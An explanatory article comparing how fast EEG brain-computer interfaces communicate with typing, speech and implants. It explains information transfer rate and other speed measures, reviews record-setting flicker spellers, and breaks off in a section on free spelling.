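# How fast EEG brain interfaces are compared with typing, speech and implanted brain interfaces

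## How the speed of a brain interface is measured

A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns recorded brain activity into commands, text or speech. Researchers develop BCIs mainly for people who cannot type or talk because of paralysis, for example after a stroke, a spinal cord injury or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. The user looks at a letter on a screen or tries to move a paralyzed hand, and software infers the intended letter or movement from the brain's electrical activity. The electrodes can be worn on the scalp or surgically implanted inside the skull.

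Speed determines how useful a brain interface is to its users, and it also matters for reasons beyond helping people with paralysis. Elon Musk, co-founder of the implant company Neuralink, has argued that people need a faster link to computers to keep pace with artificial intelligence. Judging that claim requires comparing brain interfaces, keyboards and speech on a common scale. This is difficult because researchers measure speed in several ways, and the same device can score five times higher on one measure than on another.

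### What the electrodes record

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity with electrodes on the scalp. The electrodes are either dry or used with gel, and an amplifier boosts the signal before a computer analyses it. *BrainForm* (2025), a paper about a game for training brain-computer interface users, attributes EEG's popularity to its fine time resolution and fairly low cost.

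EEG has poor spatial resolution. One neuron's current is far too weak to register outside the head, so an electrode on the scalp picks up the summed activity of many neurons that are active in step. Their currents spread sideways as they pass through fluid, poorly conducting bone and skin, so the voltage at any one spot on the scalp is a blend from several centimetres of cortex, the brain's outer layer. Blinks and tense jaw muscles add voltages that are often larger than the brain's. The standard remedy is to show the same stimulus several times and average the responses, which cancels much of the noise and improves accuracy but takes longer. *A Methodological Framework for Explicit Control of the Speed–Accuracy Trade-off* (Jiménez and Rodríguez, 2026) is about this trade-off.

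For this reason, fast EEG spellers show the user a set of options and detect the brain's reaction to the one the user attends to, rather than trying to read words from the signal. Some flash the rows and columns of a letter grid and look for the P300, a positive swing in the EEG about 300 milliseconds after a rare event the user was watching for. Others make each target flicker at its own frequency. The visual cortex responds at the same frequency as the target the user is looking at, so this response, the steady-state visual evoked potential (SSVEP), identifies that target.

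An intracortical implant is an array of electrodes in the cortex that records the firing of individual neurons or small groups of them. *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* (Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues, 2017) describes a system used by three people who had silicon arrays of 96 electrodes, each 1 to 1.5 millimetres long, in the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand. The system sampled every electrode 30,000 times a second and registered a spike, the electrical pulse of a firing neuron, whenever the voltage crossed a threshold. The skull does not blur this signal as it does with EEG, but the implant requires brain surgery, which carries risks of bleeding, infection and seizures.

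### Bits and the information transfer rate

The bit is the unit for comparing all these systems. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) introduces it with the game Twenty Questions. A well-chosen yes/no question halves the remaining possibilities, and its answer carries one bit, so twenty answers are enough to single out one item among 2²⁰, or about a million. Picking one of N equally likely options conveys log₂ N bits, the number of halvings needed to get from N options to one. For a speller with 40 equally likely targets, each selection conveys 5.32 bits.

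The figure of 5.32 assumes that the system never picks the wrong target. To allow for mistakes, most of the field uses the information transfer rate (ITR), which the neuroscientist Jonathan Wolpaw and colleagues popularised in papers of 1998 and 2002. It needs three numbers: the number of targets N, the share of correct selections P, and the time per selection. The bits per selection are

B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P) / (N − 1))

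and the ITR is B divided by the time per selection. The formula comes from a more general quantity, mutual information, which is the amount by which seeing the system's output narrows down what the user intended. The first term is the information in a perfect selection. The two other terms are negative and take away the doubt that errors leave behind.

A speller with 40 targets would convey 5.32 bits per selection if its user made no errors. If 95% of selections are right, errors reduce this by 0.55 bits, about 0.29 because a reader can't tell which selections are wrong and 0.26 because a wrong selection could have stood for any of the other 39 targets. That leaves 4.77 bits per selection, or 3.67 bits/s if each selection takes 1.3 seconds. EEG papers usually report the rate per minute, which here would be 220 bits/min.

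### The achieved bit rate

Work on cursor control often uses a plainer measure, in which every wrong selection cancels a correct one. Pandarinath and colleagues define the achieved bit rate as

log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) / time

with zero as its floor. Their reasoning is that of a typist: a wrong letter needs one extra correct selection, the backspace, before the text is back where it was. The N − 1 fits the same picture, since a working keyboard has to give up one of its targets to the backspace key. To measure the rate they divided the screen into a grid of six by six squares and lit one of them in green at random. The participant moved the cursor there and selected it, the next square lit up at once, and this went on for two minutes. Time that a participant spent without managing any selection stayed in the denominator.

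In the example speller, 100 selections take 130 seconds, of which 95 are correct and 5 are wrong. The net 90 selections carry 5.29 bits each, which gives 3.66 bits/s, practically the same as the ITR. The two measures should be close when accuracy is high and differ noticeably only when errors are common. Pandarinath and colleagues computed both for their three participants, and each participant's averages agreed to the first decimal place.

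Both belong to what may be called the selection scale, which compares channels by how many equally likely targets a user can pick per second. It suits menus, games and cursor control, where no target is more likely than another, and it allows a fair comparison between an EEG interface that uses a flickering grid and an implant that moves a pointer.

### Actual and theoretical rates

All of these rates are divided by time, but laboratories differ on which seconds to count. In a flicker speller, the user has to move their eyes from one target to the next before the system can start collecting useful data. The actual ITR includes the time for this eye movement and the theoretical ITR leaves it out. If the 1.3 seconds in the example consist of 0.8 seconds of flicker and 0.5 seconds of eye movement, the same user, brain signal and software have an actual ITR of 3.67 bits/s and a theoretical ITR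 of 5.96 bits/s (358 bits/min).

Researchers commonly allow half a second for the user's eyes to move between targets. *Text Sequence Stimulation for High-Speed and Comfortable SSVEP-BCI*, which describes a speller with 40 targets, adds this to the data time. Other kinds of interface have other gaps. *A Dual-Branch Spatiotemporal Framework with Dynamic Weighted Permutation Entropy* deals with motor imagery, in which users imagine moving a limb and the software guesses which movement they have in mind. Its ITR counts the recording window and the computing time but omits the cue, the feedback and the rest between trials, all of which a user of the finished device would have to sit through in some form. The theoretical rate is a fair way to compare two algorithms on the same recordings, but it always overstates how fast a person can communicate. The overstatement grows as the flicker gets shorter,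 because the eyes still need the same half second to move.

### The text scale

Neither version of the ITR measures how much a person can write. Zheng and Meister point out that taking the logarithm of the number of keys on a keyboard hugely overestimates the information in a typist's keystroke, because English is so predictable. After "the United Stat", almost nobody needs to see the next letter. Averaged over a text, a letter carries only about one bit. Expert typists depend on this predictability, and their speed drops steeply when they have to type random characters.

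The one-bit figure goes back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. In 1951 he had people guess a text letter by letter, and from their success rate he estimated that it carried between roughly 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can now be used to check this. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) gives 2.56 nats per token. A token is the word fragment that such a model processes as a unit, and a nat is 1.44 bits. At three to four characters per token, this is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, which is within Shannon's range.

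Typing speed can be converted to bits per second by counting five characters per word and one bit per character, so 12 words per minute equals one bit per second. This is the text scale, which compares channels by how fast they deliver English text. On this scale, Zheng and Meister put an advanced typist at 10 bits/s and a comfortable narrator at 13 bits/s.

The example speller does much worse. After corrections it yields 90 good characters in 130 seconds, which is about 8.3 words per minute and 0.69 bits/s, or anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9 bits/s across Shannon's range. Its ITR of 3.67 bits/s is more than five times the 0.69 figure because the two measures assign different amounts of information to a selection. ITR treats each selection as a choice among 40 equally likely targets, worth 5.32 bits before errors, whereas in running English the same selection adds one largely predictable letter,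 worth about one bit. Errors don't explain the gap, since they lower both measures by about the same amount.

Real data show the same shrinkage. Speier, Arnold and Pouratian (2013), in *Evaluating True BCI Communication Rate through Mutual Information and Language Models*, recalculated the information rate of their own P300 speller, which had an ITR of 0.55 bits/s (33 bits/min). The rate fell to 0.44 bits/s when they accounted for some letters being more common than others, and to 0.26 bits/s when they also accounted for the two preceding letters. After corrections, the speller produced 6.4 characters per minute, or about 0.11 bits/s at one bit per character, which is again a fifth of the ITR.

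The selection scale is also valid. A channel that carries 3.67 bits/s could in principle deliver 3.67 characters of English a second, or 44 words per minute, if every selection were a choice among 40 equally likely continuations of the text. Letter-by-letter spelling wastes most of that capacity because it takes as much effort to select the "u" after a "q" as the first letter of a surname. But an efficient menu would have to change with every selection, and the user would have to read it each time.

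### What a language model contributes

Spellers usually recover some of the waste with a language model, which supplies a prior, a starting estimate of how likely each letter is given the text so far. The speller then needs less evidence from the brain to choose a likely letter. After a "q", a faint response to "u" is enough, while a "z" would need a strong one. The model can also offer whole words for selection, as phone keyboards do.

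*Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models* (Parthasarathy, Soetedjo and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much word prediction speeds up an EEG speller. It uses EEG recordings from 78 healthy volunteers to simulate each of them spelling out the 7,892-character Declaration of Independence on a six-by-six flashing grid. The basic scheme reached an ITR of 0.87 bits/s (52 bits/min), and word suggestions from the better language models raised this to about 1.25 bits/s. GPT-2, released in 2019 and small by present standards, did as well as LLaMA 3.3. A hypothetical model with perfect word prediction reached only 1.30 bits/s, so better prediction could add almost nothing within this design. The remaining delay comes from reading the brain signal, since one pass through the grid's flashes takes 1.5 seconds and most people need several passes. These are offline simulations with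 every error corrected, and the rates omit the models' computing time, so a live system would probably be somewhat slower.

Each scheme used the same recordings, so the gain of about 0.4 bits/s comes from the regularities of English, not from a better reading of the brain. A comparison of brain interfaces should not count those regularities as information from the user. The text scale already excludes them, so it needs no further deduction for the model. A letter that the model could have predicted carries close to zero bits whether the user or the model supplies it, and the average of one bit per character already includes all such letters. Two systems that deliver the same correct text at the same pace therefore get the same rate, even if the user picked each letter in one and the model filled in most of them in the other.

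Only words the user meant should count toward an interface's speed. A strong language model can turn a garbled signal into a fluent sentence that the user never intended, and those words should be counted as errors.

ITR can miss the benefit of word prediction altogether. Speier and colleagues reanalysed a 2011 experiment in which 24 people used a P300 speller with and without word prediction. Participants produced 5.3 finished characters a minute with prediction and 3.1 without. However, their accuracy was slightly lower with prediction, and so was their ITR, at 0.30 bits/s against 0.32.

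### Where the information transfer rate goes wrong

The formula's assumptions also fail in other cases. It assumes that all targets are equally likely and that each selection is independent of the one before, neither of which is true of language. It also assumes that errors are spread evenly over the wrong targets, and it does not account for correcting mistakes.

In practice, errors cluster. A user of a flashing grid who misses the target usually selects a neighbouring row or column, and *Prediction of Auditory and Visual P300 Brain-Computer Interface Aptitude* calls the formula invalid for such spellers for that reason. Uneven errors also matter for flicker spellers: *Information transfer rate in BCIs* (2024) compared two target-identification methods on two well-known SSVEP datasets and found that they changed the result more than unequal target frequencies did. The formula often underestimates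 the information rate, because a wrong letter that is probably next to the right one still gives some information about it. Speier and colleagues found a case with 54% accuracy in which allowing for the pattern of errors raised the estimate from 0.22 to 0.30 bits/s. This extra information may not be useful, though, since a person reading the text is unlikely to consult the grid layout.

Researchers still assume that errors are spread evenly across the wrong targets because this saves a lot of work. Without that assumption, they would need a table of how often the system selects each target for each one the user intends. For a 40-target speller, that table has 1,600 cells, and few experiments run long enough to fill it. *Performance assessment in brain-computer interface-based augmentative and alternative communication*, a 2013 survey of measures for communication aids, notes how much the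 assumptions reduce the data needed to calculate ITR. Nearly every paper reports accuracy, number of targets and time, so anyone can compute an ITR afterwards.

ITR's lack of a penalty for corrections is a bigger problem. Speier and colleagues imagine two users who each type the same ten characters in ten minutes and leave no errors in the text. The user who made mistakes and corrected them gets the higher ITR, because the corrections add selections. On a 36-letter grid, a user who makes no mistakes gets 5.2 bits/min, while one who makes five mistakes, deletes them and retypes the letters gets 6.2 bits/min.

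The table shows the effect of cutting the example speller's flicker from 0.8 to 0.3 seconds and accepting more errors. All three rows are for 40 targets, and the rates are in bits/s.

| Accuracy | Seconds per selection | ITR | Achieved bit rate | Text after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.3 | 3.67 | 3.66 | 0.69 |
| 75% | 0.8 | 3.99 | 3.30 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 2.10 | 0 | 0 |

The version with 75% accuracy is better by ITR but worse by the other two measures, and a quarter of its selections would be wrong. When half the selections are wrong, the user cannot finish a word because new errors appear as fast as the user can backspace over old ones, yet the ITR is still above 2 bits/s.

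The practical bit rate is meant to fix this by counting two extra selections for each error. But some papers, such as *Exploring Combinations of Different Color and Facial Expression Stimuli for Gaze-Independent BCIs*, apply this correction to a figure that already includes the ITR's deduction for errors. Speier and colleagues point out that errors then count twice. For the example speller, counting errors twice gives 3.30 bits/s, while counting them once gives 3.68. Speier and colleagues also reanalysed 11 published studies and found that a different measure could have reversed or altered the result in six of them.

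In 2026, Jiménez and Rodríguez replaced the single score with two, one for time saved and one for accuracy kept, with an adjustable weight on each. They tuned P300 systems on recordings from 63 people, using either their own measure or information transfer rate (ITR). In two of their three tests, tuning by ITR gave results closest to those from their measure with 70 to 80% of the weight on speed. In the smaller dataset, of eight people, about 40% of the configurations tuned by ITR fell short of 80% accuracy, against about 10% when the weighting favoured accuracy. This is good evidence that ITR favours speed, at least for spellers that decide when to stop collecting data. It does not by itself establish how much weight speed should get. That depends on the use, because errors that are tolerable in typing would be dangerous in steering a wheelchair.

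Li (2026), in *Advancing ITR as a standard metric for real-time BCI performance assessment*, started from a brain-controlled wheelchair built by Li's group, which finished its course much faster than those in earlier studies but had a low ITR. Li's replacement measure keeps the log₂ N term and subtracts for delay and low accuracy. In simulated driving, it predicted how long a task would take, provided that the driver's accuracy had been measured just before. The work is a master's thesis without peer review, and Li ran the only test of the measure, so it is stronger evidence of a failure of ITR than of the new measure's merit. Bekhelifi and Mebtouche (2026), in *Which Metric Reflects the Spelling Rate Accuracy in Event-Related Potential—Based Brain—Computer Interfaces?*, studied a narrower question about P, the accuracy term in the ITR formula. A P300 speller classifies single flashes, and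 they asked which of the usual scores for that task go with correct letters. Scores that account for the rarity of the target flash did best on datasets of 6 and 54 people. They did not compare ITR with alternative measures.

No replacement is generally accepted. *Rethinking Brain–Computer Interfaces for Soft Robotic Systems*, a 2026 review, repeats earlier complaints that the field has no standard way to evaluate online performance and that papers often report even the ITR inconsistently or incorrectly.

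ITR and its variants measure how reliably a system tells its own options apart. *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) objects that none of them accounts for whether those options include what the user wants to say. Speier and colleagues had encountered a smaller version of this problem in a study where a grid of nine characters had a slightly higher ITR than a grid of 36, although nine characters cannot spell most English words. The problem is bigger for speech decoders with a fixed vocabulary. A decoder that recognises 50 equally likely words without error conveys log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits, per word, but its user still cannot say a name that is missing from the list.

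## The fastest EEG spellers in the laboratory

The highest rate reported for an EEG interface in live use is 7.9 bits/s (473 bits/min), an average over ten people at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Tsinghua researchers claimed 50 bits/s in an earlier paper, but that is a theoretical rate, which, unlike the 7.9, leaves out the time for eye movements. Both interfaces rely on flicker, and the user only looks at one place on a screen after another.

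### How one screen holds 200 targets

*A High-Speed Visual BCI Based on Hybrid Frequency–Phase–Space Encoding* (Ming, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that holds the live record. The paper appeared in 2025 as a preprint titled *High-Density EEG Enables the Fastest Visual Brain-Computer Interfaces*. The screen shows 40 flickering squares, each about 4 centimetres wide, in five rows of eight. Each square holds up to five small white crosses that don't flicker, one in the middle and the others about a centimetre above, below, left and right of it. A target is one cross in one square, so 40 squares with five crosses each give 200 targets on a screen no bigger than a desktop monitor.

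The software identifies the square the user is looking at from the rhythm of its flicker. Each square's brightness rises and falls as a sine wave at its own frequency, from 8 to 15.8 Hz in steps of 0.2 Hz. The EEG response contains that frequency and its multiples, so an 8 Hz flicker also produces signals at 16 and 24 Hz. In a long recording, frequency alone would be enough to identify the square, because an 8.2 Hz flicker gains a full cycle on an 8 Hz flicker after five seconds. But a fast speller records for only 0.2 or 0.3 seconds. In 0.2 seconds the 8 Hz square completes 1.6 cycles and the 8.2 Hz square 1.64, so the two signals are almost the same.

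For this reason the squares also start at different points in their cycles. Each is shifted by 0.35π radians, or 17.5% of a cycle, from the square with the next lower frequency. That is over four times the 4% of a cycle by which neighbouring squares drift apart in 0.2 seconds, so in short recordings neighbours are distinguished mainly by their starting phase. Frequency and phase together were already enough to distinguish the targets in the 40-target spellers of the 2010s.

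The crosses are the new part. The visual cortex maps what the eyes see, with the left half of the view on the right side of the brain and the right half on the left. When a user looks at the right-hand cross, most of the flickering square lies to the left of their gaze, so the response at the back of the head shifts to the right. Looking at the left-hand cross shifts it to the left. The lower cross gives a broad response that is strongest low on the back of the head, and the upper cross gives a narrower one higher up. The rhythm is the same in every case, and only its distribution over the scalp changes.

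Picking up such differences takes many electrodes, because a spatial pattern has to be sampled at many points, while one well-placed electrode can follow a rhythm. Most flicker spellers use nine electrodes at the back of a 64-channel cap, with close to 3 centimetres between neighbours. Ming and colleagues used a 256-channel cap, with 1.5 centimetres between neighbours, and analysed the 66 electrodes over the visual areas. With half a second of data, using these 66 electrodes instead of only the nine usual positions improved recognition of the 40 squares by just 1.3 percentage points, but improved recognition of the five crosses within a square by 15.5 points.

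The decoding itself is a form of template matching:

1. The user looks at every target 18 times while the system records. The average of the 18 responses to a target becomes its template.
2. From the same recordings, the software computes a weighting of the electrodes, over short stretches of time, that makes responses to different targets as different as possible and responses to the same target as similar as possible. This method is called task-discriminant component analysis.
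3. When the user makes a selection, the software skips the first 140 milliseconds after the flicker starts, because the signal needs about that long to get from the eye to the cortex. It splits the rest into five overlapping frequency bands, so that the multiples of the flicker frequency also count.
4. It applies the weighting, correlates the result with every template in every band and adds up the squared correlations. The target with the highest total is the output.

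The templates and everything else the software uses to identify a target come from the user's own recordings, so a new user needs a calibration session before starting.

### The test behind the 473 bits per minute

Fifteen healthy people aged 23 to 34 took part in a first round. They sat 70 centimetres from the monitor with chin and forehead on a rest, which keeps the neck muscles relaxed. For each selection, the screen marked the next target for half a second by turning its cross red and framing its square in red, and then all the squares flickered for half a second. Each person went through all 200 targets 18 times, making 3,600 selections in an hour, not counting breaks.

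This round was offline, so the participants got no output. Ming and colleagues calculated afterwards how well the software would have done with fewer targets and shorter flicker. The table gives the averages at the best flicker time for each number of targets, with the half second for moving the eyes included in the timing.

| Targets | Flicker (s) | Accuracy | Actual ITR (bits/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
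| 40 | 0.2 | 97.6% | 7.2 |
| 80 | 0.2 | 92.6% | 7.8 |
| 120 | 0.2 | 86.4% | 7.8 |
| 160 | 0.2 | 82.3% | 7.7 |
| 200 | 0.3 | 81.3% | 6.9 |

Putting two crosses in each square instead of one makes the speller faster. Beyond two, each added cross makes the others harder to recognise, and the loss in accuracy cancels the gain from having more choices. The 200-target version was slower than the 40-target version. Eight of the fifteen people did best with 80 targets, four with 120 and three with 160.

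Adding electrodes increased speed more than adding targets did. With nine electrodes and 40 targets, the same people reached 6.2 bits/s. Using 66 electrodes raised this to 7.2 bits/s, and also doubling the number of targets raised it to 7.8. With nine electrodes, doubling the targets added only 0.2 bits/s.

Ten of the fifteen came back on another day for the live test. Each used the number and position of crosses that had worked best for them, and Ming and colleagues also adjusted the flicker time, because 0.2 seconds was too short for some people to shift their attention. Six people used 80 targets, two used 120 and two used 160, with flicker times between 0.2 and 0.3 seconds. After another 18 rounds of calibration, they went through their targets five more times, with the software's choice shown on screen after each selection. The mean rate was 472.72 bits/min (7.9 bits/s), and individuals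 ranged from 425 to 551 bits/min (7.1 to 9.2 bits/s). The "± 15" reported with the mean is a standard error, and the spread between people was about three times as large.

The fastest participant's published rate of 551 bits/min can be checked by hand. This person chose among 160 targets with 96.88% accuracy, taking 0.75 seconds per selection (0.25 seconds of flicker and 0.5 seconds to shift gaze). A perfect selection is worth log₂ 160 = 7.32 bits. Errors at this accuracy reduce that to 6.89 bits, and 6.89 divided by 0.75 seconds is 9.19 bits/s, or 551 bits/min. Over ten minutes, the participant made 25 errors in 800 selections (five rounds of 160 targets). The achieved bit rate is 9.14 bits/s, close to the 9.19 calculated above, so the record does not come from fast and careless selection.

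This result depends on the cue. The screen told participants where to look next every time, so they never had to choose a target or search for it. Each target had a number from 1 to 200, and the output was these numbers rather than text. Letters, punctuation and common words could be put on 160 targets, but a user would then have to find the right one, and Ming and colleagues did not test how long that takes.

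They call their rates "upper bounds" for this kind of interface, because blinks and head movements would disrupt the signal more outside the laboratory, especially with such short recordings. They did not record eye movements separately, so they cannot say how much of the system's ability to tell crosses apart comes from activity in the visual cortex and how much from electrical signals produced by the eyes. This uncertainty affects the claim that the system reads fine spatial detail from the brain, but not the measured speed. The participants were all young, had good vision, and had already spent an hour with the interface. Fitting the cap takes 30 to 50 minutes, and for the fastest participant the second calibration alone took 36 minutes (2,880 selections) before a ten-minute test.

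With personal settings, the average was 8.1 bits/s offline and 7.9 in a live test on another day, with fresh data and ten of the same people. So the offline average was not inflated by the usual problem of picking each person's best settings and reporting the result from the same data, where some settings win by luck.

### Compared with the 2018 record

For several years the fastest EEG speller was a 40-target system that Masaki Nakanishi and colleagues published in 2018. Its users made a selection every 0.8 seconds (0.3 seconds of flicker and 0.5 seconds to shift their gaze) with 89.8% accuracy, for a mean of 325 bits/min (5.4 bits/s). The fastest user reached 377 bits/min (6.3 bits/s).

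The 2026 system is 45% faster on average. Roughly three quarters of the improvement comes from conveying more information with each selection, about 5.7 bits against 4.3, partly because there were more targets and partly because the software made fewer mistakes. The rest comes from slightly quicker selections, which took an average of 0.73 seconds against 0.8. The extra targets help with a large menu of commands but much less with letter-by-letter spelling, because the alphabet, the digits and a backspace key already fit on 40 targets, and a user who picks letters from a screen of 160 still writes one letter at a time.

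### Where the 50 bits per second come from

Shi, Miao and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and approaching maximum information rate of noninvasive visual brain-computer interface*, replaced the regular flicker with white noise. Each target's brightness jumps to a random level between dark and bright at every screen refresh, 60 times a second. The resulting signal contains all frequencies from 1 to 30 Hz in roughly equal measure. Each target always flickers with the same sequence, generated in advance, so the software can build templates as it does for regular flicker.

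Regular flicker between 8 and 15.8 Hz uses only part of the frequency range in which the visual system responds. It also overlaps the brain's own rhythm of about 10 Hz, which is present with or without flicker and interferes most with targets near that frequency. White-noise flicker spreads each target over the whole range, so the interference affects all targets about equally.

Shi and colleagues compared white-noise flicker with regular flicker on 20 people, using 40 targets. For each person, they chose the 40 of 160 random sequences whose brain responses were easiest to tell apart. With 0.1 seconds of data, the software recognised 83% of targets with white noise and 73% with regular flicker. The highest theoretical ITR averaged 38 bits/s for white noise and 31 bits/s for regular flicker. With 0.3 seconds of data or more, accuracy did not differ reliably.

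The 50 bits/s figure comes from the best of the 20 participants, who had 97% accuracy with 0.1 seconds of data. A selection among 40 targets at that accuracy conveys 4.97 bits, and dividing by 0.1 seconds gives about 50 bits/s. Adding the half second allowed for the eyes to move to the target brings the time to 0.6 seconds and lowers the rate to 8.3 bits/s. Participants didn't select targets at either speed, because each target flickered for half a second after a half-second cue. Shi and colleagues calculated afterwards how accurately the first 0.1 seconds would have identified the target.

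Theoretical rates leave out the time for eye movement, so they can keep rising as the flicker gets shorter even when the interface would be getting worse. Ming and colleagues report a theoretical average of 61 bits/s for their own 40-target version with 0.04-second recordings, which is more than Shi's record. Each selection conveys 2.4 bits, which corresponds to getting about a third of the targets wrong. Including the 0.5 seconds for eye movement lowers the rate to 4.5 bits/s, compared with 7.2 bits/s for the same people with 0.2 seconds of flicker.

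Shi and colleagues also ran a live test, which provides the results to compare with other spellers. They list eight participants, although their description of the method mentions ten recruits. Participants were cued on what to select, and each selection took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds of flicker plus half a second to shift their gaze. The eight averaged 95% accuracy and 366 bits/min (6.1 bits/s), faster than the 2018 speller, with only 21 electrodes and eight rounds of calibration.

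Participants then wrote the phrase "faster than ever" (16 characters with spaces) five times without cues, with a full second instead of half a second to find each character. Accuracy stayed at 95%, but the rate fell 39% to 223 bits/min (3.7 bits/s), entirely because of the extra half second per character.

A selection in this test took 1.2 to 1.3 seconds, with 40 targets and 95% accuracy. The earlier example speller had almost the same figures and delivered text at 0.69 bits/s, or about 8 words per minute. Participants in this test would have written at about that speed if they had corrected their errors, which the test did not require. The test was also easier than real writing because participants spelled the same short, prescribed phrase each time instead of composing their own text.

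### What the capacity of 63 bits per second measures

Besides building a speller, Shi and colleagues estimated that this route could carry at most 63 bits/s, plus or minus 20. This is an estimate of the route's capacity, not of how fast a person could communicate by EEG.

They treated the path from the screen through the eye and the visual cortex to the electrodes as a noisy communication channel, like a telephone line. The flicker goes in at one end and the EEG comes out at the other. Ten people watched a single flickering patch, which played 160 different noise sequences of one second each, and they saw each sequence six times. The part of the response that was the same every time counts as signal, and the part that differed counts as noise. Shannon's theory then gives the capacity:

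C = ∫ log₂(1 + SNR(f)) df

SNR(f) is the ratio of signal power to noise power at frequency f, and the integral adds up the contributions of all frequencies. If the signal had three times the power of the noise across a 30 Hz band, each hertz would contribute log₂(1 + 3) = 2 bits/s, and the capacity would be 60 bits/s.

Shi and colleagues' second calculation gave a much lower figure of 25 ± 3 bits/s. They used a simple linear model to reconstruct the flicker from the EEG and counted as signal only what the model could recover. They regard the result as a lower bound because the brain's response to flicker is partly nonlinear and the model misses that part. The two methods agree fairly well below 20 Hz and diverge above it. If the assumptions hold, the capacity is between 25 and 63 bits/s. One assumption is that the noise is independent of the signal and adds to it. Another is that all the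 electrodes together can be reduced to a single source, which Shi and colleagues think may make the estimate too low.

Participants in this experiment looked at a single flickering patch on a screen and had no choice to make or message to send. Up to 63 bits/s passed from the screen to the electrodes, but all of that information was about the flicker, which the computer had produced.

In a speller, the user's only input is the choice of where to look. With 40 targets, each choice conveys at most 5.3 bits, however complex the flicker is and however long the user stares. The flicker labels each target so the computer can tell which one the user picked. Better decoding can identify the target in less time, but the number of selections per minute soon depends on how fast the user can look at the next target.

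Capacity limits how short the flicker can get. At 63 bits/s, it would take at least 0.08 seconds to transmit the 5.3 bits that identify one of 40 targets, and 0.12 seconds for one of 160. Shi and colleagues also found that people with a higher estimated capacity had higher theoretical ITRs, with a correlation of 0.86 for white noise, so capacity is a reasonable measure of how good a person's signal is. But if each selection also includes half a second of eye movement, a user with 160 targets gets only 11.9 of the 63 bits/s.

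### The ceiling set by the eyes

Even if decoding were perfect and instantaneous, the user would still need to move their eyes to each new target. If each move takes half a second, the rate cannot exceed 7.32 bits / 0.5 s = 14.6 bits/s with 160 targets, or 10.6 bits/s with 40. Ming's fastest participant reached 9.2 bits/s, 63% of the limit for 160 targets, and better electrodes or algorithms can recover only some of the remaining 37%.

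Adding targets raises the ceiling slowly, because each doubling adds only one bit per selection, or 2 bits/s at this pace. If each of the roughly two million pixels on Ming's monitor were a target, the ceiling would be 42 bits/s, and reaching 63 bits/s would take about three billion targets. No one could aim their gaze that precisely, and Ming's results show that decoding starts to get worse somewhere between 80 and 200 targets.

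The weak point of this calculation is the conventional half second, which laboratories chose to give people enough time to notice a cue and move their eyes. The eye movement takes well under a tenth of a second, and a person usually starts it about 0.2 seconds after a cue appears. If trained users managed with 0.3 seconds, the ceiling for 160 targets would rise to 24 bits/s. But that pace seems hard to keep up. Ming and colleagues consider 0.8 seconds per selection close to the limit of human gaze control, and some of their participants could not keep pace at 0.7. Without a cue, half a second is too short. Shi's participants had one second to find each letter, which lowers the ceiling to 5.3 bits/s for 40 targets and 7.3 for 160.

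### The record and more typical results in 2026

No EEG interface appears to have beaten 473 bits/min in a live test by October 2026. In offline tests, Ming and colleagues raised their average for 80 targets from 7.8 to 8.5 bits/s by stopping the flicker as soon as the software's confidence was high enough, instead of after a fixed time. *Text Sequence Stimulation for High-Speed and Comfortable SSVEP-BCI*, published in June 2026, still describes the best flicker interfaces as exceeding 400 bits/min.

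The speller in that study is closer to what a good laboratory system achieves when speed is not the only aim. Strong flicker is tiring to look at, so the speller replaces flashing squares with Chinese characters that change several times a second, in white on a black background. The characters light up about 14% of the area that a flashing square would. Fourteen people used a 40-target version with a half-second cue and 0.7 seconds of changing characters. They averaged 93.7% accuracy and 235 bits/min, or 3.9 bits/s, half of Ming's record. Individuals ranged from 174 to 266 bits/min (2.9 to 4.4 bits/s). Two people made no errors and reached the top of that range, which is the most that 40 targets can give at 1.2 seconds each. Participants rated the characters as more comfortable than ordinary flicker, though they had watched each for only five minutes. Earlier interfaces designed to be easy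 on the eyes had reached at most 2.6 bits/s.

The live results side by side, with the half second or more for the eyes included:

| System | Targets | Seconds per selection | Accuracy | Actual ITR (bits/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakanishi and colleagues, 2018, cued | 40 | 0.8 | 89.8% | 5.4 |
| Shi and colleagues, cued | 40 | 0.7–0.8 | 95% | 6.1 |
| Shi and colleagues, free spelling | 40 | 1.2–1.3 | 95% | 3.7 |
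| Ming and colleagues, cued | 80–160 | 0.7–0.8 | 91.9% | 7.9 |
| *Text Sequence Stimulation*, cued | 40 | 1.2 | 93.7% | 3.9 |

Xiaogang Chen, Xiaorong Gao and Yijun Wang co-wrote all four studies, so the progress since 2018 comes largely from one circle of laboratories. The figures are also easier to compare, because the groups calculate ITR in the same way and allow the same half second in cued tests. Ming and colleagues have published their raw recordings, so others can check the decoding. Repeating the live result would require a 256-channel cap and participants willing to complete the calibration.

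## EEG when users write their own text

Participants in the record tests followed on-screen cues showing them where to look. People writing their own messages have to think of the words, find each letter, and notice and fix mistakes. Under those conditions, a good flicker speller produces about three or four words per minute. EEG interfaces that don't rely on flicker produce fewer, or no usable text.

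### A flicker speller without cues

Renton, Mattingley and Painter (2019), in *Optimising non-invasive brain-computer interface systems for free communication between naïve human participants*, built a flicker speller, published its code and tested how well people could write their own words with it. They doubted that earlier records showed this. Xiaogang Chen and colleagues' 40-target speller from 2015 had reached 4.5 bits/s (267 bits/min), but its users typed the single phrase "HIGH SPEED BCI" three times, with a minute's rest in between. Most had used such interfaces before, and they had also practised on 200 selections with the target highlighted. The phrase contains only nine different letters, but Chen and colleagues used 40 as the number of targets in the ITR formula.

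Counting nine targets instead of 40 cuts the rate by almost half. At 90% accuracy, a selection among 40 targets conveys 4.3 bits and a selection among nine conveys 2.4. Using 40 is defensible because the software had to rule out 39 other targets every time, without information about which letters would come up. But the test did not show that the other 31 targets worked equally well, and the formula assumes that users need all 40 equally often. The free-spelling rate of 3.7 bits/s that Shi and colleagues reported in 2023 has the same weakness, since the phrase "faster than ever" also has only nine different letters.

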